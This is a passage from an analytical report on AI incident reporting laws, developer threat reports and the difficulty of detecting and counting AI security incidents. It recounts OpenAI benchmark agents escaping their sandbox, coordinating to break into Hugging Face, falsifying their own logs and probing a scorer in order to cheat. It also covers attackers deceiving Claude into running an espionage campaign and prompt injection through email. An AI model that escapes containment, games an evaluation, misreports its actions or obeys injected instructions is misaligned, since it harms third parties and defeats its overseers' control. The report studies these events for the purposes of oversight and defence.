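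KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches but has no comparable public disclosure rule for AI developers. If personal data had leaked, Hugging Face might have had to tell its users about the break-in. The company whose agents carried it out could still have legally stayed silent under SB 53, if Cal OES's reading of the law is correct.

### GovAI's proposed changes

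The GovAI brief notes that several jurisdictions already had reporting duties, yet the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that agents had breached. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses. If OpenAI had stopped its agents just before they reached Hugging Face, the case for a report under the present laws would have been weaker still.
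2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. This would remove most of the doubt over the EU's testing exemption and California's evaluation clause.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI did let outsiders investigate, but Mission Local reported that they agreed to cover only 18 days and not to assess its safeguards.
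4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, so that investigators can establish whose agent carried out an attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve. Since the agents falsified some of their logs, an obvious candidate is a copy that agents can't alter.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which shield companies from certain legal consequences if they report early and candidly.
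7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and ensure that the whole industry receives the lessons.

OpenAI supports part of this. In August, it called for SB 53 to go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a post in which the company asked the state to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Monitoring would help developers notice such incidents, but a duty to monitor would not by itself require them to report what they find.

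### Burden, over-reporting and confidentiality

The number of reports could become a serious problem if the law covered near misses. Arnold and Llerena note that METR found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. At the August hearing, Anthropic's Kyla Guru said the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. If the definition of an incident included every blocked attempt, one developer might file thousands of reports, and the few that mattered would be hard to find.

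Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one task, because a mechanism designed for all three may be too broad for anyone to act on. The warning is reasonable, although the Forum's members have an interest in lighter duties. An emergency team needs a few urgent facts within hours, while a researcher looking for patterns can wait months for a fuller account.

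Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report more kinds of incidents but keep the burden of most reports low. Only the most serious incidents need an immediate response from the authorities. For others, a developer could send a brief notice while it is still containing the problem and a full report afterwards, or cover several events in one periodic report. Regulators could stop asking for reports on a type of event once they understood it well. This seems a better way to limit over-reporting than requiring reports only for incidents that cause death or injury, which excludes rare and informative cases along with trivial ones.

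Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must report only what its risk assessment uncovers, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company can have less to report by doing a superficial one. Voluntary disclosure similarly discourages openness, because a company that volunteers details attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for everyone and letting companies anonymise and combine some reports.

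Confidentiality is also a reasonable concern, because a useful report may describe an unfixed flaw, a developer's security arrangements or an unreleased product. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law and requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report on.

A safe harbour that kept a developer's candid account out of court would disadvantage victims who needed that account to claim compensation. A narrower version could protect the developer from some regulatory penalties for what it reported early, without restricting private claims.

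### From a regulator's file to other defenders

A notice to a regulator is not yet threat intelligence, partly because it may contain little detail. Cal OES's reporting mechanism must collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. New York asks for the same four items, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). A developer could truthfully provide all four in one paragraph without describing the weakness, the method or any indicators of compromise. California lets the developer amend the report later but does not require it to.

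From such a paragraph about the Hugging Face attack, officials might learn that agents had escaped and entered another company's systems. A different platform would still not know how the agents got in, what traces they left or whether to search its own logs. Arnold and Llerena list further questions that a thin report would leave unanswered, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and how quickly it alerted those affected. Reports under the EU code are meant to include more, such as the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but they go to the AI Office.

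The receiving agency would still have to obtain the missing technical details, turn them into a warning and send it out. The AI laws permit some of this but require very little of it.

In California, Cal OES or the attorney general "may" send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The list does not include companies, ISACs or the victim. Large developers also send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries might contain the earliest signs of a problem, but the clause on passing reports to other bodies does not mention them. Arnold and Llerena criticise restrictions of this kind because the federal government may be best placed to act on the information.

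Snow testified that the state's cybersecurity centre was in direct contact with CISA, the FBI and the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves state and local governments. A warning could reach defenders through those contacts, but the law doesn't require anyone to write one. It requires only an annual report to the Legislature and the governor, starting in 2027, that combines and anonymises the incidents Cal OES has reviewed. The report must leave out information that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity.

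New York's law authorises the Department of Financial Services to transmit incident reports, Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but again does not require it to warn defenders. Under the EU AI Act, national authorities must notify the Commission of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Article 78 binds officials to confidentiality, though paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable agreements. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Office could therefore tell American officials about an incident that the developer did not have to report under American law. An ordinary security team would still need those officials to pass on a warning.

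The general cybersecurity laws do more to inform other defenders. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must inform affected users about an exploited vulnerability or severe incident and, where necessary, about the measures they can take. Where appropriate, it must do so in a machine-readable format. NIS2 requires organisations to tell customers about significant incidents likely to disrupt their service, and national authorities to alert other affected EU countries where appropriate.

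CIRCIA comes closest to requiring threat intelligence. Once its rule is in force, CISA must immediately review each report for links to a continuing threat or vulnerability. If it finds one, it must quickly distribute anonymised indicators and defensive measures to those who need them. A report from a company attacked through its AI assistant could then help warn others, if the final rule covers the company and the incident is serious enough.

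## What developers, victims and evaluators publish themselves

Much of the public evidence about attacks that involve AI comes from companies that chose to publish it and decided how much to release. A developer can read what an attacker typed into its model and what the model did in response, and a victim can examine its own servers.

### From a suspicious account to a threat report

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators work. They learn of concerning activity from detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, outside partners or published sources. They review the activity to work out what the person was doing and how, and try to identify them if the evidence allows. Anthropic bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its safeguards, and shares them with governments, other threat intelligence teams or the public "when relevant".

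Automated tools do part of the search for misuse. Google protects its Gemini models with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, and with protections inside the models. One message is often weak evidence, because an attacker and a company's own security tester may ask a model the same question about a network. Investigators therefore need to see a longer stretch of activity, or several accounts together.

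Stolen accounts make this harder. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's latest threat report, describes an activist hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on other people's API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from its owner, and the hacker's tool switched between keys to blend in with the owners' traffic.

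The public sees a small and unusual selection of this work. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Its September 2026 report describes a few dozen operations in seven areas, from hacking to weapons development. Anthropic writes that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so readers can learn what capable attackers have tried but not how common such attempts are.

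### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities. It announced the case on 13 November, about two months later. Anthropic labels people it has caught misusing AI "GTG", short for Generative Threat Group.

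According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The deception worked until the sustained activity alerted Anthropic. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking in.

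Anthropic made four main claims:

- A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.
- The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them.
- Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.
- This was, Anthropic believed, the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale.

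The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic gives no reasons for connecting the group to the Chinese state. It bases its estimate of Claude's share of the work on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. A person typing could not keep that up, so the claim that software was driving the attack is convincing. The percentage is harder to check because Anthropic does not explain how it calculated it. In one of its two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes. Measured by time alone, the human share would be about 1% to 14%, whereas Anthropic estimates it at 10 to 20% of the effort.

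Anthropic also reported facts that weaken the more alarming interpretation. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security tools. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

The report names no victims and lists no indicators of compromise. A security team that read it in November could learn to watch for unusually fast, parallel exploration of its network, but the report gave it no addresses or file hashes to search for. Anthropic shared information privately with affected organisations and industry partners, so some defenders may have received these details.

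Outside researchers soon objected to Anthropic's account. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quoted Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, who doubted that attackers could get models to do what they wanted so reliably when other users couldn't. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Other critics complained that the account lacked the indicators outsiders needed to check it or look for the same attackers.

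Beaumont's point is compatible with the report, because Anthropic admitted that the tools were not new and claimed novelty for the division of labour. Claude's fabrications and the small number of successful break-ins partly answer Tentler's doubt, since they suggest that the attackers did not get reliable cooperation either. The complaint about indicators is the strongest of the three, because readers have to take Anthropic's word for who the attackers were and how much Claude did.

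Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story. The case embarrassed the company because its safeguards had failed for a while, but it also advertised a very capable product. Anthropic ends the report by urging security teams to try AI for defence, and mentions that its own investigators used Claude extensively on the case.

### Current reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives defenders more technical detail. Several of its hacking cases have sections on indicators of compromise, including network addresses the attackers used and the identifiers of their Telegram groups. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic also included snippets of malicious code and prompts.

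The attributions are also better supported. Anthropic connects one group, GTG-20006, to Russian espionage because of an operator's language, methods and choice of targets, and because its findings agree with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. Microsoft, using different evidence, had described one of the group's methods, which involved compromised hotel wifi, in a July 2026 report. Malpedia, a public library of malware research, now uses Anthropic's labels too, indexing its reports by GTG number.

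Published indicators can go out of date quickly. In the same case, GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild any program that was recognised. Rebuilding a program would also give it a new hash.

Anthropic's choice of facts still suits it in places. It reports no misuse of its most advanced models except one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* points out that Anthropic names two Chinese competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek, among the companies it accuses of copying its models. Both claims may be true, but Anthropic benefits from them and holds most of the evidence.

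OpenAI's recent reports deal mainly with covert political influence, so they contain a different kind of evidence. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI considers likely to be Chinese. One group produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other criticised American technology policy and tariffs. The report includes screenshots of the resulting social media posts and describes work reports that the operators had asked ChatGPT to edit, but it does not include a list of indicators.

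OpenAI needs new data centres, so it benefits if readers associate opposition to them with a foreign government. But it also reported that most of the posts got little or no response and that it found no evidence of the campaigns spreading further. It placed the second campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to rate the reach of influence operations. A company that only wanted to exaggerate the threat would probably have left out these findings.

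Some of the connections OpenAI draws are weaker than others. It linked the second group to accounts on X that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had leaked, based on behaviour such as reposting each other's material and quoting the same unrelated post within a few hours. None of those accounts seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models.

Developers may also be unable to verify what their users write. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported that Russian operators had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). These reports described a fake think tank and an operation that tricked schools in Peru. OpenAI could prove that the operators had written the reports, but not that everything in them had happened. The operators had even asked ChatGPT to find events for which they could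 falsely take credit, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*. A Peruvian news outlet had reported on one of the school events, which gave OpenAI some outside confirmation. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned or who was ultimately behind them.

The GTG-1002 logs have a similar weakness, because the model fabricated some of the successes recorded in them. In both cases the developer had to look for evidence outside the conversation.

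Evidence from other companies can help AI developers link accounts on their services to known threats. In one case from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) connected banned accounts to groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. At least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Korean-speaking malware developers whose traces overlapped with a report by the security firm Trellix. Such links matter because an AI developer usually sees only part of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts and may use different models for different tasks.

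Google has a wider view than either company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on Gemini activity, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that organisations hire to investigate break-ins. Google can therefore compare what attackers asked a model with what investigators found on victims' machines. A later edition listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page also covers misuse of other companies' AI tools.

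Google's main claim in May was that it had, for the first time, identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented that". Google was suitably cautious about both AI's role and whether it had prevented an attack. Google sells threat intelligence, and the report's web page includes an invitation to request a demonstration.

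### How the 2026 agent incidents became known

Threat reports about misuse describe wrongdoing by others. In 2026, AI developers also had to explain what their own agents had done during tests, without any outside attacker.

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software that OpenAI ran internally, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The facts came out over almost six weeks:

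- **11–13 July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure.
- **20 July:** OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.
- **21 July:** OpenAI (2026) published its preliminary findings, to which it added updates on 28 and 29 July.
- **Late July:** Hugging Face published a technical account of the attack.
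- **5 August:** OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a 91-page analysis.

OpenAI had noticed unusual activity internally but did not at first connect it to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the sequence from the Black Hat talk. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. Without that conversation, the public might have known about the break-in for much longer without learning whose agents were responsible.

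Other incidents took longer to emerge. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Google confirmed an incident from May. The Australian government learned on 10 September that a Medicare portal had been accessed on 18 June.

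| Incident | When it happened | Who spoke first | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | 16 July | 5 days from the start; 10 days for OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Google's incident | May | Google, in a confirmation | September | Three to five months |
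| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Notice to the Australian government | 10 September | 84 days |

The delays are not quite comparable, since the Medicare date is when the government learned of the incident, which may not be when the public did. But the only disclosure within a week came from a victim that had detected the intruder itself. When the victim doesn't detect the intrusion, everyone else depends on the developer to search its logs and disclose what it finds.

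### How the accounts of the Hugging Face attack changed

Early disclosure gave defenders a warning, but some of the first explanations were incomplete or wrong. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its models had gone to extreme lengths to find solutions for the benchmark and had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Five weeks later, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to get solutions. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They already had a way to produce the answers, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating.

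This difference matters to other companies that host AI material. Wijk and colleagues' account suggests that an agent could look for records of earlier test runs as well as answer keys, so protecting only the answer keys might not be enough.

Hugging Face had good evidence for what happened on its servers, but its account was limited in a different way because the agents' written reasoning was in OpenAI's logs. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write the account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious, Fortune reported in July. Wijk and colleagues found from the written reasoning that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and had joined in anyway. Both findings can be true, since an agent can act cautiously while doing something it has identified as wrong, but someone who read only the victim's account would have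 formed a milder view of the agents' conduct.

OpenAI's early notices also presented the event as more sudden than it was. In its 26 August report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier.

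These later admissions make the report more credible because they made OpenAI look worse. Other statements need more caution. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims in a heading that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This reassures customers, but it concerns what would have happened with different settings, and the outside investigators did not test it.

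### What METR and Redwood could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. They received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the raw text in which the models reasoned before acting. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers at OpenAI.

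The investigators were able to reconstruct the agents' cooperation in detail. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. They checked a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That search would tend to miss agents that read the board without attacking anyone. OpenAI later ran a broader search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. The investigators revised their report substantially after each return visit, which suggests that the two days originally planned would have produced a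 much poorer account.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, from which nearly all the data came. The parties agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and the role of the benchmark. OpenAI had asked for the question about the benchmark. Several other subjects were excluded:

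- how the behaviour arose in training;
- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request data. After the incident, OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, so the investigators could study what it had done but could not run it under new conditions.

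OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. The investigators stated that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI drew on their work for its own report, but they did not see that report before publication or check its claims. The two reports of 26 August therefore don't independently confirm each other.

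Agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this technique but could not rule out subtler falsification. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches of activity.

The three investigators could not read all the material, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to find patterns and select passages. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They checked samples by hand but still had to accept much of its analysis.

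Despite these limits, the investigation improved on the company's own account. It corrected the likely motive, established that hundreds of agents had cooperated, and identified the questions outside its scope. METR had called for fuller inquiries into such incidents before it published this analysis. According to The Decoder, these would also examine which training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR accepts that a fuller inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

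## Why many AI security incidents go undetected, unproved or uncounted

METR and Redwood could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because the victim had noticed an intruder and OpenAI had kept records. Many incidents probably lack one or both. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists six filters that an incident has to pass before it appears in a public database:

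1. Somebody is able to detect the harm.
2. Somebody recognises that an AI system was involved.
3. A record of the event exists and survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. A database picks up the report.
6. The event fits the database's definition of an incident.

The losses compound from one filter to the next. If, hypothetically, 70% of incidents passed each of the six filters, a database would list about 118 of every 1,000 incidents. If one filter then began letting every incident through, the database would list about 168, even though the number of attacks had not changed.

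The AI assistant that forwards customer records because of instructions hidden in an email could drop out at any of these points.

### Attacks that look like normal use

A company's usual security tools monitor its network, devices and user accounts. They detect little when an attacker uses an email to give instructions to the company's AI assistant. The assistant reads the email, as it is supposed to, and sends another from an account that has permission to send email. No malware runs and nobody steals a password. The attack works because the model treats a sentence in the email as an instruction, and ordinary monitoring doesn't record that.

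More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on AI incident management on 14 May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's report on the workshop warns that monitoring networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injections, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. Participants wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of activity inside the AI system that conventional tools don't capture.

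The report summarises talks, panel discussions and breakout sessions, so its findings are the informed opinions of people who work on the problem, not measurements of how often monitoring fails. One speaker, Robert Saul, manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents. He wrote in his abstract for NIST (2026) that organisations deploy AI systems faster than they update their response plans. This is one person's judgement, though his job gives him a good view of the problem.

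Incidents can also be missed because of how they are defined. A rule that searches for unauthorised access will find nothing if the agent had permission for everything it did. According to a summary of comments sent to NIST (Technology Policy Institute, 2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that FISMA, the main US law on federal information security, and SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response, do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

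A gradual change in a model's behaviour is even harder to notice, because there may be no single moment when something goes wrong. If someone poisons a spam filter's training data so that the filter lets through slightly more of one sender's messages, the staff may assume that spammers have got better. An earlier NIST report, from March 2026, draws on three workshops and a literature review. According to ExecutiveGov, the obstacles the report identifies include logs scattered across systems and the difficulty of detecting a decline in performance over time.

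Even a conspicuous act by an AI model can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 and that nobody detected it for 72 days. The case appears in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga.

### Proving what happened

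*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes two purposes of incident monitoring: detecting incidents, and providing the technical and organisational context needed to understand their causes. A company can detect an incident without being able to explain it. Suppose a customer complains about the forwarded records and the company suspects its assistant. Investigators give the assistant the same email again, but it does not forward any records.

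This proves very little because a model's answers are partly random. If the assistant obeys the hidden instructions in one attempt out of ten, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The investigators would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once, assuming that the provider hasn't changed the model since the leak. Even a successful attempt would show only that the attack was possible, not that it caused the leak. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at the NIST workshop made the same general point about irreproducible outputs.

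The attacker's text may also be gone by the time anyone investigates. An email usually stays in the mailbox, but a web page can change within minutes. An attacker can delete the instructions as soon as they have worked, or show them only to visitors that appear to be AI agents. If the log contains only the page's address, investigators would then find a harmless page. They need a copy of the text that the model received.

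Missing logs are an old problem. Several US government agencies lacked the logs to properly investigate the SolarWinds attack, in which spies hid malware in updates to a widely used network program. According to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize 'insight' from cyber data logging* (2026), the White House budget office responded in 2021 by telling agencies to log much more. The office replaced that order in May 2026, after concluding that keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

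CISA's new guide therefore concentrates on whether logs are usable. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) lists the ways a log can fail investigators even when the equipment is working: the data arrives too late, lacks important details, has unreliable timestamps, or survives only as a summary. Summaries are a particular problem for prompt injection, because one such as "assistant processed 14 emails" would leave out the sentence that explains the attack.

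US agencies have to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. That would cover the 72 days in the Philadelphia case, but the second ShadowRay campaign may have begun 14 months before Oligo Security described it in November 2025. A victim that kept logs only for the federal minimum might have deleted the record of the original break-in before it knew there was anything to investigate.

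Keeping all records for longer puts the private customer information in them at greater risk. Workshop participants recognised this tension between preserving evidence and protecting sensitive information, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For example, a company that deletes conversations after 30 days to protect its customers may also delete proof of an attack.

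Often the company never had the full record. The model's developer, a cloud provider, a reseller or another supplier may hold it, and the company may have no contractual right to see it. Participants therefore wanted contracts to give customers audit rights and require suppliers to report incidents and provide evidence. These clauses must be in place before an attack, because a supplier that fears a lawsuit has little reason to volunteer its logs afterwards.

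The customer usually has some independent evidence. The Mitiga executive points out in TechRadar that when a supplier hosts an agent, the supplier keeps the record of the agent's steps, but the customer still has the audit logs of the systems in which the agent acted. In the example, the mail server's log would show what the assistant sent, when and to whom, but not why.

Asking an AI agent why it did something is not a substitute for a record of what it did. CISA's guide treats the output of AI tools used in logging as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. The same caution makes sense for an agent's description of its own actions, especially since some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their logs during the Hugging Face attack.

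### Whose action it was

Suppose the mail server's log survives and shows that an employee's account sent the records. The employee may have sent them, someone else may have used the employee's password, or the assistant may have sent them, either at the employee's request or because it followed the hidden instructions. If the assistant uses the employee's account, all four cases look the same in the log.

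Giving each agent its own account and credentials would separate the assistant's actions from the employee's. Workshop participants asked for stronger management of these "non-human" identities and for ways to trace an action through a chain of agents. One agent can pass a task to another, which may call a tool run by a third company. Each company might then have an accurate log of its own step but no way to connect it to the other companies' logs.

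Cryptographic signatures could help recipients check where an AI agent's message came from. In one of the filings summarised by the Technology Policy Institute, HAI.AI promotes a system in which agents sign their communications. A signature would show that an assistant's key signed an email, but not whether the assistant had followed its user's instructions or an attacker's, because it would sign in both cases.

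The problem is worse between organisations, because the victim sees the agent only from the outside. The victim may have only a network address that belongs to a cloud company and a list of commands that many models could have produced. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose agent it was. In many attacks, the use of AI leaves no trace. A model and a fluent person can write the same phishing email word for word, so the victim may report an ordinary phishing attack, and the AI component will drop out at the second filter.

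### NIST's planned guidance

NIST intends to address several of these gaps by updating SP 800-61. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The workshop report, NIST Internal Report 8621, argues that response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. NIST also plans to examine its guidance on managing logs and sharing threat information, set up a community of interested organisations, and convene a group on monitoring and containing agents.

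None of this has a deadline. The third revision of NIST's guide came out in 2025, 13 years after the second (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). NIST may well move faster this time, but a company writing its logging rules now can't wait for it to finish.

In mid-October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published related voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train or evaluate highly capable agents. The Mitiga executive objects that the document treats actions caused by a hostile prompt injection as instructed, which puts them outside its definition of a control incident. That choice is understandable in guidance about agents that exceed their instructions, but a developer that counted only incidents under this definition would leave out the forwarded customer records.

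He also criticises the list of things to monitor, which covers the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but leaves out identities and access tokens. His company has an interest in this area, but the criticism is sound for this example, because the assistant did the damage in the mail account.

### Why more reports need not mean more attacks

Once an incident has become a report, someone will probably add it to a total and compare the total with last year's. To learn whether AI systems have become more dangerous to use, one needs a rate:

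rate = incidents / exposure

Exposure is the number of opportunities for the incident to happen, such as miles driven or conversations held. Even the rate will mislead if people have become better at noticing and reporting incidents. The following invented figures for an AI assistant show both effects:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 20 million |
| Successful attacks | 200 | 200 |
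| Attacks per million sessions | 20 | 10 |
| Share that somebody notices and reports | 10% | 30% |
| Reports | 20 | 60 |

The number of attacks is unchanged and the risk per session has halved, but a newspaper that saw only the bottom row could accurately write that reported attacks had tripled. Dividing reports by sessions would also mislead, because that figure rises from two to three per million.

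Researchers can test how much this matters where reliable records exist. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, chose self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. They compared the state's collision records with AIID entries from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

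The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a significant match. The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", borrowed from how health agencies describe epidemics. The AIID and the state's data gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

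Some of this disagreement was inevitable. The AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, and the state's data never fell into that phase. The state also counts minor bumps that newspapers wouldn't cover. A smaller problem is that the paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but its dates span only 74. Even with these caveats, the AIID is a poor measure of how often self-driving cars crash.

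Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number of incidents was flat, but the number per mile driven fell. They conclude that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. The fall is consistent with the cars becoming safer but does not establish it, because the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate were constant, chance would produce a trend at least that strong about 27% of the time.

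*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, which shares three authors with that paper, gives stronger figures. US federal crash reports for self-driving vehicles rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is the weak point, because the researchers had to estimate it from Waymo's published milestones and two quite different figures for its market share.

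The paper's method starts by defining the events to count, the period, the subjects, and what those subjects are exposed to. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and classifies the trend. If the evidence is too weak, the analyst should label the trend "unclassifiable".

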